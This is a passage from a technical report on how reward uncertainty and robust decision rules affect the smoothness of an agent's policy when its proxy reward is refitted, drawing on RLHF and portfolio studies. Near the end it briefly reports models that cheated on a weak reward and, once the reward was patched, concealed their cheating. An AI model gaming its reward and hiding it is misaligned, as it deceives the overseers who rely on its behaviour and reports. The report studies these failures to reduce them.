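A 10,000-fold increase in stakes therefore justifies about 100 times as many observations. If the agent studies each new proxy that thoroughly and discards the old ones, its response becomes about 10 times as steep. The argument that stakes cancel depends on the agent's evidence staying fixed, but larger stakes give the agent (or its developer) a reason to improve that evidence.

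### Uncertainty that data cannot remove

Some reward uncertainty would remain no matter how much data the agent had. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions are still possible after unlimited demonstrations or comparisons of various kinds, and in almost every case there are many. This seems to answer the worry that a capable agent will stop behaving smoothly as it learns more.

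However, the remaining uncertainty is often irrelevant to the agent's choices. Skalse and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of data determine which policies are optimal. If the same policy is optimal under every reward in the posterior, a posterior sampler always follows that policy, however wide its posterior is. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only the order of outcomes. Suppose an agent knows that a good outcome is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and a third is worth something in between. It cannot learn from noiseless comparisons whether getting the third for certain is better than a 50% chance of each of the other two.

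The remaining uncertainty matters more when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards depend on the state an action leads to, data from one environment can leave the reward almost completely unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in another. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* had a related problem, since it could not learn the value of lava from any amount of data from a map without lava. Reward uncertainty can therefore keep even a well-informed agent's behavior smooth in unfamiliar situations. But the refitting loop collects data on whatever the agent is currently doing, so it removes uncertainty about familiar behavior first. Skalse and colleagues also find that combining data from several environments could reduce the remaining uncertainty.

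Whether lasting uncertainty affects behavior also depends on the agent's decision rule. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, argues that Bayesian agents are cautious because they might learn more. When an expected-reward maximizer no longer expects to learn more, it switches abruptly between actions at the point where their expected rewards are equal, however uncertain it remains. Posterior samplers and robust agents still respond to the uncertainty in that case.

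Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and optimize it as if it were the true one. They propose instead choosing whatever minimizes the largest possible loss over all the rewards that fit. For an agent choosing a policy, that loss is regret, so their proposal is minimax regret over those rewards. They call the remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data. When two roads have equal estimates, the uninformativeness is u/2 and the slope of the agent's response is 1/(2u), so halving the uninformativeness doubles the slope.

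Evidence that reduces the measurement noise without narrowing the bounds has the opposite effect on this minimax-regret agent and can make its behavior smoother. Suppose the true gap lies within 1 of a gap the agent can measure. If the noise has standard deviation 0.8, the optimal rule from the section on regret is a step. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the optimal rule of the form Φ(x/s) in that section has a steepest slope of 0.64, and with no noise the slope is 0.5.

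The table shows how each kind of capability affects the steepness of the agent's policy response. It assumes that reward uncertainty grows in proportion to the stakes. In every row, larger stakes also make the data react s times as strongly to a given change in policy.

| Agent | Stakes s times as large | More options | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, fixed k | s times as steep | same bound, but k must grow with the logarithm of their number to limit the loss | no direct effect |
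| Posterior sampling | no change | same bound for a given shift in the posterior | steeper if proxies replace one another; each proxy matters less if they accumulate |
| Maximin, L₂ ball | no change | bound grows in proportion to their number | steeper as the ball shrinks |
| Minimax regret | no change | can jump with three or more | steeper as the bounds narrow; can be smoother as noise falls |
| Quadratic penalty, fixed λ | s times as steep | same bound | no direct effect |

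## How much reward smoothness costs

An agent whose choice probabilities change gradually with its proxy must sometimes take the option it rates as worse. Suppose it chooses between roads A and B, and x is A's estimated reward minus B's. If it takes A with probability p(x), it loses on average x(1 − p(x)) of estimated reward when x is positive and −x·p(x) when x is negative. Limiting the slope of p to at most L puts a positive lower bound on the largest of these losses.

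### The cheapest smooth rule

Take a positive gap x and its mirror image −x. The losses at the two gaps add up to

x(1 − p(x)) + x·p(−x) = x(1 − [p(x) − p(−x)]).

The gaps are 2x apart, so p(x) − p(−x) is at most 2Lx, and the two losses sum to at least x(1 − 2Lx). The larger loss is at least half of that, or x(1 − 2Lx)/2. This bound is highest at x = 1/(4L), where it equals 1/(16L). Every rule with slope at most L therefore loses at least 1/(16L) of estimated reward at a gap of 1/(4L) in one direction or the other.

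The linear rule p = 1/2 + Lx, cut off at 0 and 1, has exactly this worst loss. Its loss at a positive gap x is x(1/2 − Lx), which peaks at 1/(16L) when x = 1/(4L). On two roads, no other rule with the same slope limit has a smaller worst loss. Two agents from earlier sections follow the linear rule. The minimax-regret agent that knows its bounds exactly has L = 1/(2u), and the agent with a quadratic penalty has L = 1/(2λ).

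The table sets each rule so that its steepest slope is 1. For other slopes, divide the losses by the slope.

| Rule | Setting | Gap with the largest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | u = 0.5 or λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Posterior sampling, normal posterior | σ = 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.068 |
| Softmax | k = 4 | 0.32 | 0.070 |
| Maximin, L₂ ball | α = 1 | 0.58 | 0.160 |

Posterior sampling and softmax lose only about a tenth more reward than the minimum. The L₂ agent loses two and a half times the minimum because its response is steepest just before it commits to one road, so over most of the range it responds less steeply than the limit allows.

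### The loss a convergent loop requires

The van loop is sure to settle if the slope of p stays below 1, but an agent that meets this condition must lose more than 0.0625 at some gap. That is an eighth of the largest gap the designer posts. In a setting M times as demanding, the slope must stay below 1/M, and the loss exceeds M/16 if gaps as large as M/4 occur.

The convergence condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even so, a rule in the van loop cannot settle with a smaller loss of reward by being steep in a few places, at least if it treats the two roads alike and never takes A less often when the gap in A's favor grows. Suppose that p(x₀) is at least 1/2 + x₀ for some positive gap x₀. Whenever the posted gap is x₀ or more, A's next share is at least 1/2 + x₀, so the next gap is −x₀ or lower. By symmetry, the gap after that is x₀ or more again, and the loop never settles. A loop that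 settles from every starting point must therefore have p(x) < 1/2 + x at every positive gap. At x = 1/4, the agent then takes the worse road more than a quarter of the time, which lowers its expected reward by more than 1/16.

A strict limit on the slope can make the agent lose nearly as much value as it would by choosing at random. In the reward model from the section on the convergence condition, the only source of strong convexity is a penalty with weight 0.01. If everything else matches the van example, M is 100 and the slope must stay below 0.01. When the gap can be as large as 1, the inequality above gives a loss of at least (1 − 0.02)/2 = 0.49, compared with 0.50 for an agent that tossed a coin.

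### More than two options

Softmax over d options loses at most (ln d)/k in average estimated reward compared with always taking the best option. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, credit this bound to Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar. The bound holds because softmax maximizes average estimated reward plus H/k, where H is the entropy of its choices. Always taking the best option has zero entropy, so softmax's total is at least the best option's estimated reward. Softmax therefore gives up at most H/k, which is at most (ln d)/k because the entropy of a choice among d options is at most ln d.

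The loss grows with d. At k = 4, an agent choosing between one good road and 99 worse roads of equal value loses up to 0.66, compared with up to 0.07 when there is only one worse road. The agent is unlikely to take any particular one of the 99, but those small probabilities add up to a large one.

As the previous section mentioned, no rule can avoid this logarithm. To state that result, let L′ be the largest possible ratio of the total change in the choice probabilities (gains plus losses over all options) to the largest change in any one reward. With two roads, L′ = 4L, because moving the rewards in opposite directions changes the gap between them twice as fast as either reward changes, and the total counts both A's gain in probability and B's loss. The two-road bound of 1/(16L) is therefore 1/(4L′).

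Epasto and colleagues extend the bound from d options to d². Suppose a route has two legs with d roads to choose from on each, which gives d² routes, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for its legs. A rule for choosing routes implies a rule for choosing the road on each leg that is at least as smooth. Suppose also that for any rule this smooth, some rewards on d roads make it lose at least δ. Let one adversary set the rewards on the first leg and another set them on the second, each trying to maximize the loss on its own leg. At an equilibrium of this game, each leg loses at least δ on average, so some set of rewards makes the whole route lose at least 2δ.

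Squaring the number of options therefore doubles the unavoidable loss. The bound is 1/(4L′) for two options, so it is log₂(d)/(4L′) when the number of options d is 4, 16, 256 and so on. For softmax, L′ equals k for any number of options, so its guarantee of (ln d)/k is at most 2.8 times the minimum.

The convergence condition puts a limit on L′. Suppose a refit changes each reward at most c times as far as it changes the proxy's parameters, and no two data points lie more than R apart. The product bound then guarantees convergence when cRL′/2 < γ/β. Any agent that meets this requirement must, for some rewards, lose more than

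(βcR/(8γ)) · log₂ d.

In the van example β = γ = R = 1, c = 1/2 and d = 2, which again gives a loss of 1/16. With 256 options and the same constants, the loss is eight times as large. For the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers of a language model, it is more than a thousand times as large, if the rewards of all those answers can vary independently over a wide enough range. A real reward model gives related answers related scores, which could make the true loss much smaller.

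Epasto and colleagues also show that the logarithm depends on how one measures the change in rewards from a refit. For changes measured by Euclidean length, they construct a piecewise linear rule whose total change in probability is at most 6/δ times that length, for any number of options. Their rule never takes an option whose estimated reward is more than δ below the best, and for two roads it is the linear rule again. For softmax with k = (ln d)/δ, the corresponding multiplier is at least (ln d)/(2δ), or about 540/δ for the 100-token answers. A designer whose refits change only a few rewards at a time can therefore get smoothness while giving up much less reward than one whose refits change all of them.

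No smooth rule can guarantee a fixed percentage of the best available reward. Suppose an agent must always earn at least 90 percent of it, and one road is worth t while the other is worth almost nothing. The agent must then take the better road about 90 percent of the time. Swapping the two rewards moves about 80 percent of the probability, however small t is, so the response has no finite Lipschitz constant. The loss from smoothness is an absolute amount, and it is proportionally largest when little reward is at stake.

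### Estimated, expected and true reward

All of these losses are in estimated reward, which treats the estimate as correct. An agent with a posterior could also measure loss in expected reward under that posterior, but smoothing never helps on this measure because expected reward is linear in p.

A good prior can still justify acting against the proxy. In an earlier example, the agent's prior favored road A by 0.1 and the noise variance was four times the prior variance. If the designer's proxy favors the other road by 0.2, the posterior mean still favors A by 0.04, so an expected-reward maximizer takes A even though it scores 0.2 lower on the proxy.

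Posterior sampling gives up a modest amount of reward on average. In the previous section's example, a posterior sampler with a standard normal prior gains 0.40n/(n + 1) from n observations, while an expected-reward maximizer gains 0.40√(n/(n + 1)). The sampler keeps 71 percent of the maximizer's gain after one observation and 94 percent after seven. Seven is the largest number of observations that still guarantees convergence when each proxy replaces the last.

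Smoothing can increase the true reward when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the true gap could be anywhere within u of a positive estimate x. A maximizer takes road A and could lose up to u − x. The minimax-regret agent loses at most (u² − x²)/(2u), so it reduces the worst true loss by (u − x)²/(2u) but gives up x(u − x)/(2u) of estimated reward. With u = 1, the trade-off is as follows.

| Estimated gap x | Estimated reward given up | Reduction in the worst true loss |
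|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Smoothing is cheap insurance near a tie and expensive insurance when the estimate clearly favors one road.

### The price of robustness

*The Price of Robustness* (Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, 2004) introduced a related measure, the drop in a plan's estimated performance when the planner protects it against errors in the data. The method assumes that only a limited number of the uncertain values can be wrong at once, and estimated performance drops further as that limit rises.

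The same measure applies to the maximin agents on two roads. The table shows the maximum estimated reward each agent gives up and how much smoothness it gains.

| Uncertainty set | Largest loss of estimated reward | Steepest slope of p |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball | 0 | none (jump) |
| L₁ ball | α/2 | none (jump) |
| L₂ ball | 0.16α | 1/α |
| Independent intervals, half-widths a and b | the difference between a and b | none (jump) |

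An agent can therefore sacrifice reward for robustness without becoming smooth. With a known default, for example, the maximin agent can give up almost α of estimated reward while its behavior still jumps. Bertsimas and Sim's method carries the same risk because its uncertainty sets have flat sides and corners. This shape keeps the planner's problem a linear program, whose solution can jump from one corner to another after a small change in the data.

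The L₂ agent does become smooth, but it sometimes gives up more estimated reward than it gains in worst-case reward. With α = 1 and a gap of 0.58, it gives up 0.160 of estimated reward and raises its worst-case reward by only about 0.064. At an exact tie, where spreading its choices doesn't reduce estimated reward, its worst-case reward rises by 0.29.

### Training on a wrong reward

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, tested whether regularization protects true reward in practice. They used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that adds an entropy bonus, to train agents on altered rewards, then scored the agents on the original rewards over 1,000 episodes. The weight on the bonus is 1/k in this report's notation.

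One task was to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. Wherever the true reward was −5 or lower, a random amount averaging 5 was added, which made poor positions look much better than they were. Agents trained with some entropy did better on the true reward than agents trained with none, but an entropy weight of 1 hurt performance. In the other task, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah had to run, and about 3 was added wherever the true reward was zero or negative. Agents trained with some entropy again did better than those trained with none, and performance worsened when the weight rose to 2.5.

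An example with two separate choices shows why a moderate weight might work best. Suppose that in the first choice the estimate favors the wrong option by 0.1, while the right option is truly better by 1. In the second, the estimate correctly favors an option by 1. An exact maximizer gets only the second choice right, for a total loss of 1. An agent that chooses at random loses an average of 0.5 on each choice, so its total is also 1. A softmax agent with k = 4 loses 0.60 on the first choice and 0.02 on the second, for a total of 0.62. Smoothing helps here because the serious error is in a choice that looks nearly tied. It would have helped much less if the estimate had been wrong by a wide margin and right by a narrow one.

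The experiments do not isolate this effect. An entropy bonus also makes an agent explore more during training, which can improve its score even when the reward is correct. Husain and colleagues altered the rewards in only one way per task, always by raising low ones, and they did not measure how far the policies moved when the reward changed.

### Evidence from investment portfolios

Investors have faced a version of this problem for decades. In the standard model, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor estimates each asset's average return and picks the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. Best and Grauer (1991) found that the resulting portfolios can be extremely sensitive to the estimates. In portfolios without short selling (betting against an asset), a surprisingly small increase in one asset's estimated return removed half the assets but hardly changed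 the portfolio's overall return and risk.

The investor's response is continuous, because the penalty for risk makes the objective concave, but the concavity can be very weak. Suppose two assets have monthly returns with a standard deviation of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.9. An investor with low risk aversion (a coefficient of 1 in Markowitz's model) splits the money evenly if the assets' expected returns are equal. If the estimate for one asset rises by 0.025 percentage points a month, the investor moves everything into it. Keeping the even split instead would lower the investor's objective by only 0.006 percentage points a month.

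*Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty* (Garlappi, Uppal and Wang, 2007) studies an investor who puts a confidence interval around the estimated returns and optimizes for the worst returns within it. In tests on eight national stock indices, the resulting robust portfolios were steadier over time than standard ones and earned more return per unit of risk in months not used to make the estimates.

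*Portfolio Optimization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Kellerer, 2019) replicated the study and added a measure of turnover, the total change in portfolio weights each month. Every month from January 1980 to July 2001, the investor used the previous 120 months of data to estimate returns and chose a new portfolio. A higher robustness setting means a wider confidence interval.

| Portfolio | Monthly return divided by its standard deviation | Monthly turnover |
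|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.025 | 2.06 |
| Standard, no short selling | 0.175 | 0.21 |
| Robust, setting 1 | 0.138 | 0.44 |
| Robust, setting 3 | 0.219 | 0.20 |
| Equal split | 0.221 | 0 |
| Lowest risk, ignoring estimated returns | 0.259 | 0.07 |

All these portfolios except those in the second and fifth rows lie on a single scale from the standard portfolio to the lowest-risk one. When the investor's doubt covers all the assets jointly, the robust portfolio is a weighted average of those two. Along this scale, more robustness improved both stability and return per unit of risk, all the way to the point where the investor ignored the estimated returns.

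This is evidence that smoothing can raise true performance, but the estimates in this case contained very little information. Kellerer notes that returns in this dataset are especially noisy, and that the lowest-risk portfolio does not perform best on every dataset. A designer whose proxy is informative should expect to lose more by ignoring it. *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Choices* (2016) reports a result more favorable to robustness, in which a rule combining Bayesian learning with robust choice significantly outperforms the equal split and several other leading methods.

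The benefit may also come from shrinking the estimates, which does not require a worst-case criterion. Bernd Scherer argued in 2007 that robust portfolios of this kind add nothing to Bayesian ones, because a Bayesian investor who discounts the estimated returns also holds a weighted average of the same two portfolios. The two methods differ only in how heavily they weight the lowest-risk portfolio, and with the robust method the investor must choose the robustness setting by judgment.

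The returns in the table leave out trading costs, which make stability more valuable. If trades cost 0.5 percent of the amount traded, the standard portfolio with short selling loses about 1.03 percent a month to them, more than its average return of 0.64 percent. At the highest robustness setting in the table, the loss is about 0.10 percent a month, against an average return of 1.04 percent.

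## Evidence from training language models on uncertain rewards

Developers of language models can observe reward uncertainty directly, by training several reward models on the same data and comparing their scores. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, describe how a reward model predicts people's choices. It gives each answer a score R, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

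1/(1 + exp(−(R(y) − R(y′)))).

Developers fit the reward model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. They then train the language model on the reward model's scores, usually with a KL penalty.

Two reward models can disagree because each typically learns from hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far less text than the language model saw in pretraining. They can also disagree because training processes the data in random batches and usually stops after one or two passes. Their disagreement is the closest practical counterpart to a refit, although a refit also changes the data.

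In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured the disagreement among ten reward models. They trained a small language model on about 50,000 comparisons, froze it, and trained ten separate output layers on top. On four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4, so a typical standard deviation was about 2. If two answers are tied, raising one score by 2 increases the predicted probability that its answer is preferred from 50 to 88 percent. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers also varied across the models, so they differed in more than the overall level of their scores.

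These figures are a rough guide to how much refits would vary. The ten models share a frozen network and its errors, which hides some of the uncertainty. But part of their disagreement probably comes from their random starting weights, because they trained for only half a pass through the data. Fitting an output layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so longer training would have brought the models closer together.

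### A penalty weighted by disagreement

Banerjee and colleagues multiply each answer's term in the KL penalty by the variance v(y) of its scores. With R̂ as the estimated reward and π₀ as the starting model, the agent maximizes

Σ π(y)R̂(y) − c Σ π(y)v(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp((R̂(y) − m)/(c·v(y)) − 1),

where m is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The paper instead gives a policy proportional to π₀(y)exp(R̂(y)/(c·v(y))), which is correct only if every answer has the same variance. Otherwise, adding a constant to every score would change this policy, though it cannot change the optimum.)

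This penalty does make behavior smoother where the reward is more uncertain. In the two-road example, let s_A and s_B be the standard deviations of the two scores. The slope of p is then

1/(c[s_A²/p + s_B²/(1 − p)]),

which is never more than 1/(c(s_A + s_B)²). With c = 1, the van loop is sure to settle if s_A + s_B exceeds 1. As the reward models come to agree, the penalty vanishes and the agent approaches an exact maximizer.

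The paper's main theorem replaces the penalty with a hard limit on how far the policy may move. It shows that weighting the limit by variance never raises the chance that the final policy is worse than the starting model. But a hard limit does not prevent jumps. If p must stay within 0.1 of 1/2, an agent that maximizes estimated reward still jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 at a tie.

Banerjee and colleagues tested seven combinations of a language model and a source of rewards. For each, they trained 80 policies with the variance-weighted penalty and 80 with an ordinary penalty. In one combination, GPT-2 learned from the ten reward models, and a larger reward model supplied the "true" score. In the other six, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-0.5B learned from a commercial or open language model that rated the aesthetic value of a text. Each rating was an interval on a scale of 1 to 100, and its midpoint served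 as the "true" score.

The variance-weighted penalty reduced the variance of the policies' true scores by a factor of 2.5 to 9, while the average scores were statistically indistinguishable. The share of GPT-2 policies that scored below the starting model fell from 29 to 5 percent. The smallest drop was from 29 to 24 percent, for Qwen with ratings from either Gemini 1.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The benefit also shrank when uncertainty varied less across answers. Narrowing the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10 cut the variance reduction from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8 for one of the Qwen combinations.

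This narrower spread is weak evidence of smoothness. All 160 GPT-2 policies trained on the same average of the ten scores, so they differed only because of randomness in training. In the other six combinations, the policies barely improved on their starting models. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the reported averages, variances and failure rates imply a gain of about a quarter of a point or less on the 100-point scale.

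The variance-weighted penalty was probably also heavier overall. The variances averaged more than 4 on the benchmark answers, while the ordinary penalty had a fixed weight of 1. Comparing it with a fixed weight of 4 would show how much of the effect came from tracking uncertainty and how much from keeping every policy closer to its starting point.

### Marking down uncertain answers

A more common approach is to lower the score of each uncertain answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a rule for reward models that output a whole distribution of scores. An adversary can shift the distribution toward low scores but pays a KL cost for doing so. If this cost and the usual KL penalty both have weight 1/k, the agent should value an answer at

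−(1/k) ln E[exp(−kR)].

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this is μ − kσ²/2. It approaches the average score as k goes to zero and the lowest possible score as k goes to infinity. The formula therefore connects three rules that developers already apply to groups of reward models: taking the average, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

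Subtracting kσ²/2 makes the agent more cautious but doesn't make its behavior smoother. The policy is still a softmax with inverse temperature k, so when the agent chooses between two roads, the policy's steepest slope is still k/4. The subtraction only moves the point at which the agent is indifferent, as independent intervals did for the maximin agent.

The markdown can even make behavior less stable, because a refit also changes the estimated variance. Hahami and colleagues note that a variance estimate from five reward models has a typical error of about 71 percent. Suppose k = 4, and two answers have equal average scores and each have a true variance of 0.5. Overestimating one variance by 71 percent lowers that answer's value by 0.71, which raises the probability of choosing the other from 50 to 94 percent.

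The paper is theoretical and does not measure the effect on answer quality. It cites a finding by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues that groups of reward models can share failure modes. If every model in a group makes the same error, the models don't disagree, so none of these rules would correct it.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies a markdown to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The method subtracts κ(y) from the implied reward of each answer, with a larger κ for answers that have few informative comparisons. The resulting policy is the original one multiplied by exp(−kκ(y)) and rescaled, so it needs no retraining. If κ stays fixed, the policy's steepest slope on two roads is again k/4.

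In a small grid world with twice the usual randomness, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced constraint violations by 73 percent. In the language-model test, reweighting a 0.5-billion-parameter model left its accuracy on human preferences unchanged at 0.58, though it slightly widened the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes how a system selects its answer without changing its training. The language model writes several candidates, and the system scores each by applying the same exponential formula to ratings from several people or reward models. The most successful variant takes the candidates that score within a small margin of the best and picks the one with the least disagreement among its ratings.

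In a test with human raters, this variant's answers averaged 8.08, compared with 7.56 for the usual method of picking the candidate with the highest average rating. On the worst tenth of prompts, the averages were 7.62 and 6.73. Zou and colleagues used one group of raters to select answers and another to evaluate them, so the gain does not come from fitting the evaluators' own ratings. In automated tests, the variant's proxy reward was slightly lower, for example 4.46 instead of 4.53 with Llama 3.1 on one benchmark. Estimating disagreement increased response time by 1.5 to 3.2 percent.

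Quality improves substantially, but a small change in scores can still greatly change how often the system selects an answer. Suppose the language model writes answers A and B equally often, and the system picks the highest-scoring of eight candidates. A user sees A 99.6 percent of the time if A scores slightly higher than B, and 0.4 percent of the time if a refit reverses the order. The margin creates another threshold, since the system can select a candidate with little disagreement as soon as its score comes within the margin of the best.

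### Guarding against whole reward functions

The adversaries in the next two methods choose a complete reward function, so the agent can gain by spreading its behavior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy on the behavior of a reference policy. After solving for the adversary's best choice, they have the agent maximize

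ρE[R̃] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E[R̃]²).

Here R̃ is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and E[R̃] is its average under the new policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the reference policy's.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a small grid world and language-model training. In the language-model test, a 70-million-parameter model provided the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model provided the true reward. Compared with occupancy-regularized policy optimization, an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy, the new method achieved higher worst-case reward and remained competitive on true and proxy reward. Using a group of reward models improved true reward only slightly in the language-model test. The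 new method's main overhead is longer training of the network that estimates the difference between the two policies' behavior.

For the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues also scored each trained policy on 1,000 sampled rewards at several levels of correlation. Their policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlation levels. As in the experiments of Gadot and colleagues, this test changes the reward but keeps the policy fixed, so it cannot show how a retrained policy would differ.

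The exact solution can jump, because rescaling the proxy magnifies tiny differences. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers equal probability and their proxy scores are 0.001, 0 and 0. The rescaled scores are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. If the agent always gives the first answer, χ² and E[R̃]² both equal 2, so the penalty is zero and the agent gets the highest possible value of the objective. If refitting the proxy changes the scores to 0, 0.001 and 0, all the probability moves to the second answer.

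Minimax regret has a better claim to smoothness. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to an L₁ ball of radius δ around the reward model's scores for each prompt. With two answers, the policy is the familiar ramp with slope 1/(2δ). With n answers and a large enough δ, each answer gets probability

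1/n + (R̂(y) − R̄)/δ,

where R̄ is the average score.

With a smaller δ, the jump returns that we found earlier for three or more options. If one of three answers leads the other two by x, its probability rises to 2/3 and then jumps to 1 as x passes δ/2. The training algorithm replaces a maximum in the objective with a smooth approximation. This makes the exact solution continuous, though it can still change steeply where the jump was.

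For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a language model of 0.5 billion parameters with several methods, using five random seeds per method. A larger reward model, which agreed with the proxy on 85.7 percent of comparisons, provided the held-out score. The table gives each method's gain over the starting model when its held-out score peaked during training. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the regret method is a modified version of GRPO.

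| Training method | Gain in held-out score | Gain in proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Average minus a disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The regret method gained 13 percent more held-out reward than GRPO, with a lower proxy score and negligible extra computation. The maximin method, which guards against the worst possible reward, did much worse than ordinary training, even though it moved the model about as far from its starting point as the regret method did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism. When the set of possible rewards is an L₁ ball, the maximin penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, not on which answers the proxy ranks highest. They prove that if the proxy ranks answers correctly,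 the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the maximin policy's.

In the experiment, the choice of robust criterion strongly affected overoptimization, at least with small models and a reward model as the judge. The experiment did not measure smoothness, because every method used one fixed proxy for training. An agent that avoids exploiting the errors in one proxy can still change its answers abruptly when refitting the proxy changes how those answers rank.

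### Changing the reward and retraining

*The Policy Cliff* comes closer to testing how a model responds when its reward changes. Developers usually train a language model on several rewards at once, for example for mathematics, coding and safety. Xu treats the model as optimizing a single "effective reward" that combines these rewards using weights that can depend on the prompt. The earlier theorems about ties apply to this combined reward, so changing the weights can make behavior jump even if every individual reward stays the same.

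Xu supports this account with controlled perturbation experiments on multi-reward training, and treats evidence from varying the training data mixture as only suggestive. Perturbing training and comparing the resulting models is a more relevant test than rerunning training under the same conditions. Xu presents the experiments as evidence that multi-reward training is unstable, which is the problem reward uncertainty is supposed to solve, but they do not establish that an uncertain or robust agent would respond more gradually. An abrupt change in a trained model also cannot prove a true discontinuity, because a steep but continuous response would look the same unless the perturbations were very fine.

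Xu also reviews cases that resemble a single refit. Models trained on a weak reward learned to cheat openly. Developers then patched the reward to discourage this, which led the models to conceal their cheating instead. The patch may not have been a small change to the reward, so these cases do not measure sensitivity.

None of these studies refits a reward model on the policy's own outputs over several rounds and measures how far the policy moves each time. Wolf and colleagues did refit for four rounds, but their main results concern true reward and overoptimization. A direct test of smoothness could start with two reward models, R₀ and R₁, fitted to different halves of the same preference data. The experimenter would train a separate policy on each of the blends

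(1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, for t = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.

A smooth agent's behavior should change gradually along this path, while an agent that jumps should show most of the change in one or two steps. Finer steps there would help distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Training five policies on each blend, with different random seeds, would show how much variation comes from chance and would take 55 training runs per method. Banerjee and colleagues trained 1,120 policies for their main comparison, so the test is feasible with small models.

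The total variation distance between two language models' distributions over complete answers can be close to 1 even when their answers are similar, because the models word them differently. More useful measures of how much a policy has changed would include how often the model refuses, flatters or makes false claims, and the average length of its answers.

The experimenter could then run the full loop for ten or more rounds. In each round, people or a fixed judge would compare the latest model's answers, and the experimenter would fit a new reward model to those comparisons and retrain from the same starting model. If the changes in both reward and behavior shrank by a steady factor each round until they were no larger than random variation, that would be good evidence of convergence.

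The comparison would include an ordinary KL penalty, the variance-weighted penalty, minimax regret, and posterior sampling with a separately drawn reward model for each copy. The experimenter should adjust the strength of each method so that all reach the same true reward in the first round. Otherwise, a method could appear smooth only because it had learned less from the reward. Every method should also combine old and new preference data in the same way, since pooling makes successive refits differ less however the agent behaves.
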